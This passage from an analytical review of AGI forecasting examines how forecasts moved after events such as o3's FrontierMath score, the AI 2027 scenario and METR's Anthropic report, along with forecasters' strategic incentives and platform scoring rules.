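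In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was about 10% too high. Epoch AI calls this a slight overreaction, and the review's author admits to overreacting too. The announced score was partly to blame, since Epoch AI's own test later gave o3 only about 19%. Different people may also have answered before and after the announcement, so this shift too could partly reflect a change of sample.

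### Asking people in advance what would move them

A forecaster can also say beforehand how a future event would change their forecast. If the event happens, researchers can check whether the forecast changes as the forecaster said it would.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected such promises in a 2025 study of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, so that some two-year period would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. They then asked how likely this would be if AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' median rose to 18%.

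An answer like this also commits the forecaster to a change if the event doesn't happen. Let p be today's forecast, c the chance of the event, q the forecast if it happens and r the forecast if it doesn't. The martingale rule requires p = cq + (1 − c)r, which gives:

q − p = (1 − c)(q − r)

A superforecaster whose forecasts matched both medians, 8% and 18%, and who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will outperform people on the month-long projects should lower their forecast to 3.7% if it doesn't. The formula also explains why an important event may hardly change someone's forecast. If they were nearly certain it would happen, c is close to 1 and their forecast already reflects it. Many participants said this about a benchmark of day-long research tasks, which they expected AI to master by 2027. It may also be why the experts' median barely moved, though they could instead have thought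 that the month-long projects had little to do with faster progress.

Promises of this kind could help separate the effect of evidence from the effect of an essay. Suppose AI passes the month-long test, a widely read essay about it appears the same week, and our superforecaster goes from 8% to 30%. The forecaster had said that the test result alone would justify a rise of 10 points. The essay is one possible explanation for the other 12.

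A forecaster who says they would move to 18% if an event happened will have learned many other things by the time it does, so even a perfectly rational person should end up at 18% only on average. Asking more people wouldn't fix this, because they would all have seen the same other news, so researchers would need such statements about many different events. People also have to agree on what the event means. In this study, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

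METR doesn't report following up with the 18 participants, and a group that small could provide only a few examples. LEAP could provide more, and it already has a suitable question. In its second survey, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert estimate was 60%, with a quarter of experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

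Murphy and colleagues planned to ask this question again to see how views changed. If the panellists also give new forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, the formula predicts who should move most in response to such a solution. If two people think the result matters equally, so that q − r is the same for both, the one who gave a solution a 30% chance should move by 70% of that gap, and the one who gave it 81% should move by only 19%. If the solution came long before the 2040 deadline, its timing could surprise even the second person, who would then have a good reason to move further.

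## Whether AI 2027 moved public forecasts, and why its authors' forecasts moved

The best-known AGI scenario, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the company slows down to make its AI safe, and in the other it races ahead and the AI wipes out humanity. Podcasts and newspapers discussed the scenario at length, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. *AI 2027* is therefore a strong candidate for a published analysis that moved public AGI forecasts. Its authors have also explained in unusual detail why their own forecasts changed.

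### How to test for an effect

Economists measure how news affects a share price with an event study, which compares the change in price around the news with its usual fluctuation. An event study of *AI 2027* would need:

- the publication date, and any earlier dates on which people could have learned what the scenario said
- a window around publication, long enough for people to read the scenario and update but short enough to leave out other news
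- the forecast's usual fluctuation over windows of that length
- placebo dates, when nobody published the scenario, to show how often an equally large change happens anyway
- a list of rival events that could have caused the change

The analyst first calculates the abnormal change:

abnormal change = date after − date before − usual drift

The next step is to do the same for n placebo windows and count how many (k) have an abnormal change at least as large. The probability of seeing such a change by chance is then roughly:

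p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With four placebo windows, p can't be lower than 20%. Getting it down to 5% takes at least 19.

The window for *AI 2027* has to be narrow because other news could also have moved forecasts. On 19 March, METR published a paper showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing exponentially. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Excluding both events leaves 26 days, from 20 March to 15 April, but Google released a strong new model and Meta a disappointing one during that period.

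Some forecasters also knew the argument in advance. Kokotajlo and his co-authors began the first draft in January 2024 and drew on expert feedback and wargames. Anyone who updated after reading a draft would not update again in April 2025, so an event study would miss part of the effect.

### What the Metaculus dates show

These are some of the community's median dates for the main AGI question before and after publication:

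| When | Median date | Forecasters, where known | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 1,437 | |
| By 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 | 21 months earlier |
| July 2025 | 2033 | | About 3 years later |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | | Up to 9 months later |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | About 1,800 | 6 months earlier |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | About 1,800 | 7 months earlier |

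The 2026 dates come from copies of the question page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI.

Between the February and July readings, which are the closest to publication, the date rose by about three years, away from the scenario's forecast. If *AI 2027* persuaded many forecasters that AGI was close, something else must have more than offset its effect by July. The date might have dropped in April and risen afterwards, or it might have risen further without the scenario.

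Between the two readings from spring 2026, the median moved seven months in only 17 days, which gives a rough idea of the smallest effect an event study could detect. If a typical 26-day change is about that size, *AI 2027* would have had to move the median by more than a year to stand out. With the February 2025 distribution, the probability of AGI by February 2029 would have had to rise by about 8 percentage points to move the median 14 months earlier. *AI 2027* could have persuaded many readers without producing a change that large.

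The Metaculus date fell by 21 months over the winter, before *AI 2027* came out, so comparing December with April could wrongly credit the scenario with a large drop. The new reasoning models better explain that fall, since OpenAI announced o3's results in December, though newcomers may have contributed.

The effect of METR's paper is harder to separate from the scenario's. Its data went into the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, so some people probably learned about METR's trend from the scenario. An analyst might find that the Metaculus date moved earlier during April and still not know whether the scenario or the trend caused the change.

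Other analysis may have pushed the date later. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AGI wasn't imminent because AI couldn't learn on the job as people do. In July, METR reported that experienced software developers had taken 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Between the end of December 2024 and October 2025, the forecast for the easier Metaculus question also moved later, from October 2026 to August 2027, so the cause wasn't specific to the harder question.

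We therefore can't tell from these dates whether *AI 2027* moved the Metaculus forecast. Daily readings from March and April 2025 would help. The question had been open for 1,684 days when the scenario came out, enough for 64 separate 26-day placebo windows for comparison. Individual forecasts would show whether existing users had changed their predictions or new users had joined. A study of ten influential essays would be better still, because averaging ten independent changes reduces the noise by a factor of about three.

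### METR's time horizon

AI 2027 drew on a statistical model that Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch had built to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Part of the model extended METR's trend.

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

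probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and b sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If b is 0.9, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon varies with the type of task, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any one-hour job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. It is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks when the tasks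 are picked at random from the work of AI companies.

### The model behind the scenario

One version of the April 2025 model projected the trend in AI's time horizon forward until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", started with RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. It estimated when AI would reach the highest possible score, then added time for what the test leaves out, such as working in large codebases or without quick feedback. Both versions allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The modellers ran each version many times with different assumptions to get a distribution of dates.

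In June 2025, titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique. One target was the assumption, used in a large share of the runs, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take:

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n is, the total never exceeds 10 × D. With a first doubling of five months, AI reaches an infinite time horizon in 50 months. The starting point and the goal then hardly matter:

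| | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to one working year | 65 months | 37 months |
| From 15 seconds to one working year | 94 months | 43 months |
| From 15 minutes to 1,000 working years | 115 months | 46 months |

The modellers argued for acceleration on the grounds that later doublings could be easier than earlier ones, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. If AI can eventually do everything people can, its time horizon also has to grow beyond any limit at some point. But these arguments don't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure, and titotal argued that the curve fitted past data badly.

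In the critique, titotal also objected that the RE-Bench calculation relied on a guess about the highest possible score, and that a graph the authors had posted on social media didn't match the model's typical results. More broadly, titotal worried that readers would make life decisions based on a rough model that looked rigorous.

In their reply, the modellers agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They accepted that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench, but defended the guess about its highest score, which they thought was better than fitting no curve.

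That July, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and METR's study of developers. This is better evidence that published analysis can change a forecast than anything in the Metaculus data, because the forecaster himself explained the change. But he cited both reasons for the same change, so we can't tell how much of the two-year shift was due to the corrections.

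Lifland had never based his forecast entirely on the model. In April 2025 its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he said 2030 because he suspected the model was missing something. According to an article preserved on Longterm Wiki, FutureSearch had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model. This model first estimates how much "effective compute", a combination of computing power and software improvements, AI needs to automate coding. It then simulates how further progress depends on coders, AI, experiments and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers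 than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

The new model's dates for automated coding were roughly three years later than the old one's, mainly because the modellers assumed less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Most of the change came from their decision to describe AI research differently, and AI itself had not fallen three years behind.

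### Why the authors' dates moved

AI Futures Project published a history of both men's median dates for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020, although the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. His median moved to 2027 in December 2022, after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there until January 2025.

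Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, but his views may still have changed. The median was about four and a half years away at the first date and two and a half years away at the second. Calendar drift alone could have moved it two years later over that time. For it to stay at 2027, either Kokotajlo saw enough progress to cancel the drift, or his distribution was already concentrated around that year.

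The table shows the reasons he and Lifland gave for their later revisions. The dates are medians for AGI unless the row says otherwise.

| Revision | New evidence | New argument or model | New definition or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2024: 2035 to 2032 | Higher RE-Bench scores than expected | Early versions of the timelines model | |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025: 2027 to 2028 | Slowdown in gains from pretraining | "Benchmarks and gaps" argument | |
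| Lifland, April 2025: 2032 to 2031 | | Results of the finished model | |
| Lifland, July 2025: 2031 to 2033 | METR's study of developers | Corrections to the model | |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025: 2028 to end of 2029 | No large jump in AI progress | Conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | |
| Lifland, November 2025: 2033 to 2035 | | Early results of the AI Futures Model | |
| Both, April 2026: about 1.5 years earlier | Strong new AI models | Revised doubling times; lower threshold for Kokotajlo | |
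| Both, August 2026: slightly earlier | Surveys and company revenue | Two new ways to date automated coding | Assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Both, November 2026: much earlier | METR's report on Anthropic | Simple extrapolations beside the main model | Main milestone becomes a superhuman AI researcher |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median forecast shifted later by four years in two steps, and he cited changes to the model for both. Kokotajlo's shifted later by about two and a half years, though calendar drift could account for up to a year of that. He gave less detail about his reasons, but said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

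Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, faster than in 2024 (about 185 days) or historically (210 days). But he had thought progress might be even faster, with AI reaching eight-hour tasks by August. One of the timelines modellers explained that someone like Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, should lower that estimate a little in response to the same news, while someone at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

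The explanations have gaps. Lifland moved his forecast from 2050 to 2038 between 2022 and January 2024, but says he has forgotten exactly why. He thinks he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Stated dates can also change when someone reconsiders them. A commenter on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their own views with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected the comparison and admitted that their own views "aren't that stable on reflection".

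### How newspapers turned two and a half years into seven

In January 2026, the Washington Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his AI forecast. The Post's headline, as quoted by AI Futures Project, was "The world has a few more years". The papers were right that his forecast had moved later, but they compared the scenario's modal year with a newer result based on median assumptions.

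They also treated Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Model's website showed results with Lifland's assumptions by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The website named Lifland, but this was easy to miss. The AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default, and it admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

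The mistake was still circulating in October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034" that January. About two and a half of those seven years are a real change in his forecast. About one year comes from starting at his mode instead of his median, and the remaining three or so come from ending at 2034, which was never his median for AGI, instead of at his actual median of December 2030. By October he had moved his dates earlier twice, so readers were also misled about the direction in which his forecast was moving.

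The scenario's 2027 date was not simply the most likely year either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to describe the major developments they thought most likely, then filled in details that were individually unlikely. A forum reader pointed out that a story that always takes the most likely next step tends to finish too early, because a step can run late by much more than it can run early.

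For example, suppose AGI requires three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets AGI in three years, but the most likely total is four years and the median is six. A newspaper that compared the writer's story with the median would report a three-year delay, even though nobody had made a forecasting error.

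### The first quarter of 2026

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They gave three reasons, of which only the first was new AI progress. Recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. METR had released a new version of its measurements, which showed faster growth than the old one. The two forecasters had also looked again at data they already had.

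Kokotajlo also changed how capable AI would have to be. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. A simple calculation shows how much each change might matter. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
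|---|---|---|
| Three years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year | 60 months | 44 months |

The two changes together bring the date 25 months closer. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest. The real model gives a smaller shift because it includes acceleration, but the faster trend probably mattered more there too. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update mentions no change in his threshold.

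Some researchers at AI companies also kept saying in private that they expected automated AI research sooner than the AI 2027 authors did. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave this some weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it happening by then.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate of the pace to 75%.

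This figure averages very different measures. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that AI's actual speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. The authors later attributed part of the low figure to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began, which means the grade can change without any change in AI itself.

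### August: new methods and a new condition

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had become less happy with time horizons. They explained that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

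The simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift an automated coder would provide and D is the doubling time, the wait is:

D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. But he thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04, which would make the wait 44 months.

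Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he chose a five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his own uplift numbers. The update acknowledges that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

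From August, they also made all their forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of them had imagined AI progressing without any deliberate slowdown, while their documentation implied that they had allowed for one. Changing this assumption can move a forecast even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 without a slowdown, a 20% chance of a slowdown, and no chance of AGI by 2030 if there is one. The overall forecast is 48%, so the median falls after 2030. Assuming no slowdown, the forecast is 60% and the median falls before 2030.

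### November: a report that did move forecasts

Three months later the dates moved again, and this time the authors said the main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI.

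The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027.

They got there partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But when something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the model itself may be wrong. Suppose the forecasters had seen a 20% chance that their model was badly mistaken, and that a better one would have given the METR result a 30% chance. After the result, the chance that the model was mistaken would be:

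0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 65%

Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem and looked into why the model had failed, but reached no strong conclusions. They also compared it with simpler methods. Extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

METR's number is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot check much of the report and have to rely on METR, which saw the data.

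Some people thought forecasters had moved too far. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubted employees' reports that AI made them up to 12 times faster, since answers to an OpenAI survey implied they were only about 1.3 times faster. He added that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other work, which is where people with later AGI dates expect the difficulty.

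Others had moved a long way. In 2025 Patel had doubted that AGI was close, but he now expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

The Metaculus date moved much less. Between a reading in the months before AI 2027 was published and early December, it shifted earlier by seven months, no more than it had moved in 17 days that spring. AI 2027 clearly changed some forecasters' published views, but the Metaculus date alone doesn't show that it changed the crowd's forecast.

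### Two earlier analyses

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, had a more lasting influence on how people forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared this with several biological quantities, from the computation a child's brain performs while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations) to all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution (about 10⁴¹). She then estimated when someone could afford each amount, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median forecast for such AI was around 2050.

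Two years later she moved it to 2040. She explained the revision carefully, but it still mixed all three causes. She had new evidence, because progress had been surprisingly fast. She changed her model by giving more weight to the possibility that AI could learn from short tasks. She also lowered her bar for transformative AI, since automating AI research might be enough to bring about the rest.

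The 2022 survey on deference suggests that some people adopted Cotra's number, and Lifland thinks her revision may have contributed to his own move to 2038. Others used her method but not her number, including Kokotajlo, who argued in 2021 that AI would need far less computation and so got much earlier dates. The AI Futures Model also starts with an estimate of how much effective compute AI needs, but that estimate is based on AI's performance rather than on biology.

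Cotra now relies on different evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she responded to METR's report on Anthropic by extrapolating from measured progress. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He combined growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency, each of which multiplied effective compute by about three every year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think. He estimated that these trends would produce another leap by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

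It is hard to find forecasters who adopted his date because of the essay. Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since December 2022 and had begun drafting *AI 2027* five months before the essay came out, so the shared year isn't evidence of influence. In mid-2024 Lifland did move his forecast three years earlier, but he attributes the change to the people around him. The Metaculus median was slightly later in December 2024 than in July 2023, so there was no lasting move towards 2027, though it could have dropped temporarily after the essay.

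The framework was not new either, since Cotra had already combined hardware, algorithms and spending in 2020. The essay may have had more influence on people's views of what governments should do than on their AGI forecasts. It predicted that the American government would eventually take charge of building AGI. That November, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Whether or not the essay prompted this recommendation, someone could support such a programme without changing when they expect AGI.

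## Reasons to state a forecast one does not hold

Many people who forecast AGI have a second purpose, which may be to attract investment, pass a law, gain readers or build a reputation for good judgement. Aschenbrenner's essay, for example, argued for government action as well as for a date. Publishing a date that differs from one's belief to serve such a purpose is called strategic reporting. A strategic forecast can move when the forecaster's audience or interests change, even if their beliefs stay the same.

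Strategic reporters, who state a forecast they do not hold, can look much like honest forecasters from outside. A person who misreads a benchmark and believes the resulting date has made a sincere error. A founder whose company is worth more if AGI is near may find the arguments for early AGI unusually convincing, which is motivated belief. Both would give their friends the same date they give the newspapers and would bet on it, while a strategic reporter would do neither.

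### Why forecasters herd or exaggerate

Economists have mostly studied strategic reporting among people who forecast growth, profits and share prices. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. They assume that able people tend to notice the same things, because they are looking at the same truth, while less able people see noise, so agreeing with others is a sign of ability.

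Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all get the same clue about whether AGI will come early or late, and everyone else gets a random clue. An audience that assumes two forecasters are each reporting their own clue should give the second a 60% chance of being able if they agree, and only 33% if they disagree. A second forecaster who cares only about looking able will therefore repeat the first one's forecast. Copying also lets them share the blame if both turn out to be wrong. This forecaster would copy even with better evidence of their own, unlike people in an information cascade, who copy because they want to be right.

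In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the outcome of an investment eventually helps show which managers are skilled. AGI may be decades away, so for now an audience judging forecasters' skill relies heavily on whether their forecasts agree.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, describe why forecasters might move towards the consensus even without copying each other. Suppose public information points to AGI in 2040 and a forecaster's private analysis points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2035. An audience that expects honesty can infer from this forecast that the private analysis pointed to 2030. But the forecaster's own best guess is 2035, so they expect the analysis to look five years off. They would seem better informed if the audience thought it had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, they would publish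 2037.5, the midpoint of 2040 and 2035.

This trick stops working once the audience expects it. A forecaster who cares only about reputation can then credibly say that AGI will come earlier than the consensus, but not how much earlier.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2006 that a contest with one winner has the opposite effect. Suppose twenty people compete for $1,000 by saying whether AGI will be "early" or "late", and those who are right share the money. One of them thinks "late" has a 70% chance, but expects 17 of the others to say "late" and two to say "early". On average, saying "late" would earn her 0.7 × $1,000 / 18, or about $39, while saying "early" would earn her 0.3 × $1,000 / 3, or $100. The less likely answer pays better because fewer people would share the prize.

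When forecasts are dates, a contest makes forecasters put too much weight on their private analysis. The table applies the formulas from Marinovic and colleagues to the forecaster above, before and after a hypothetical essay moves the consensus from 2040 to 2036 while the private analysis stays at 2030.

| | Consensus 2040 | Consensus 2036 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 2035 | 2033 | 2 years |
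| Forecast to look well informed, if the audience expects honesty | 2037.5 | 2034.5 | 3 years |
| Forecast to win a contest among many people | 2033.8 | 2032.3 | 1.5 years |

If forecasters care mostly about their reputations, their published dates will exaggerate how far the essay changed their minds, but if they are competing for attention, the dates will understate it.

To find out which motive is stronger, Marinovic and colleagues examined the yearly forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that honest forecasters would have given their private information 13% of the weight. The forecasters actually gave it 27%, which is consistent with forecasters competing in a contest. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could also explain the result, in which case the forecasters believed the forecasts they published.

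Other research suggests that AGI forecasters could give dates that are too close together or too far apart. Financial analysts herd more when they are inexperienced and when they forecast further ahead, which would pull AGI dates together. Older and better-known economic forecasters tend to make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. The lack of a settled consensus about AGI should reduce herding, because forecasters have no agreed date to move towards. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain.

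### What forecasting platforms reward

Platforms try to encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains one such rule, the Baseline score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2030. If they say 80%, they score 67.8 if they are right and −132.2 if they are wrong. If they exaggerate and say 90%, the scores are 84.8 and −232.2. On their own beliefs, they should expect:

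saying 80%: 0.8 × 67.8 − 0.2 × 132.2 = 27.8
saying 90%: 0.8 × 84.8 − 0.2 × 232.2 = 21.4

An honest forecast earns a better score, but the forecaster benefits only once the score arrives, and only if they still care about it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on a question that could either earn him many points soon or resolve the other way in about five years. He wrote that he probably wouldn't care about his predictions on that site by then.

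Forecasters have even less reason to be careful on the main Metaculus AGI question. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. The AGI question runs from 2020 to 2199. If AGI arrives in April 2030, someone who had forecast since the first day would get credit for less than ten of those 179 years. The highest possible Baseline score on a date question is 183, but this forecaster could get at most about 10. A year of careful thought affects less than 1% of the average, so a forecaster who wants to impress colleagues or alarm the public loses almost no points by misreporting.

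Metaculus has a good reason for counting the remaining years as zero. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a platform that didn't, was rewarding dishonesty. They describe an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. The platform averaged scores only over the days a question was open. The forecast for the first two weeks therefore counted in full if the event happened, but for only 2/52 of the score if it didn't. The best forecast to enter was:

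0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

A question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" is similar, because it can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline. Under such a scoring rule, people would have a reason to overstate the chance of AGI early on. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

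Forecasts on the open platform sometimes started too high in the way the rule encouraged, including on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. Sempere and Lawsen don't think people did this deliberately. Forecasters may learn from their scores, in which case an incentive can distort a forecast without anyone meaning to deceive.

Prizes for the top few places can also give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced a pool of about 30 people. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% with one distorted forecast, and 17.3% with two. The gain was much smaller when the tournament had ten or more questions.

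Competition also gives forecasters a reason to keep their analysis to themselves, since rivals can use it. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time for this reason. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers required three comments from each participant after getting few forecasts in the first round.

### The dispute over Metaculus points

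In 2021 Mowshowitz and another blogger, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, criticised the points system that Metaculus then used to rank people. They agreed that the scoring rule was proper, but on some questions people gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could therefore outscore someone who spent an hour researching one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, they thought this would encourage uninformed people to push good forecasts in random directions.

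Anthony Aguirre, the founder of Metaculus, replied in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). As Astral Codex Ten summarises his case, the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and a small reward for taking part encourages them to do so. People still earn many more points by being right. Anyone who only wants easy points should copy the community prediction, which does not change it.

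Copying the community prediction makes it slower to respond to news. If dozens of people had just copied the AGI date, anyone who then read a persuasive essay and updated would move the published date less. On Metaculus this effect should fade as newer forecasts arrive. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster there, thought that copying the community on every question could put a new user in the top 100 within months.

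In late 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two scores. The Peer score compares each forecaster with the others on a question and sums to zero across them, so people no longer gain on average just by taking part. The Baseline score compares each forecaster with chance, and its leaderboard adds up scores across questions, which still rewards answering a lot of them. In March 2024 Metaculus changed its tournaments so that everyone with a positive total Peer score shares the prize money in proportion to the square of that score. Metaculus hides the community prediction at first on many tournament questions to prevent copying.

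These changes removed most of the reward for careless forecasts, but they can't make the AGI question resolve any sooner.

### Companies, advocates, sceptics and forecasters with a brand

Most public figures who forecast AGI are not subject to any scoring rule, and some have an interest in a particular answer. Stock analysts are in a similar position, because their employers may want business from the companies the analysts cover. Marinovic and colleagues cite research in which more optimistic analysts had more successful careers than less optimistic analysts who were equally accurate. The bias toward optimism was smaller where more analysts competed.

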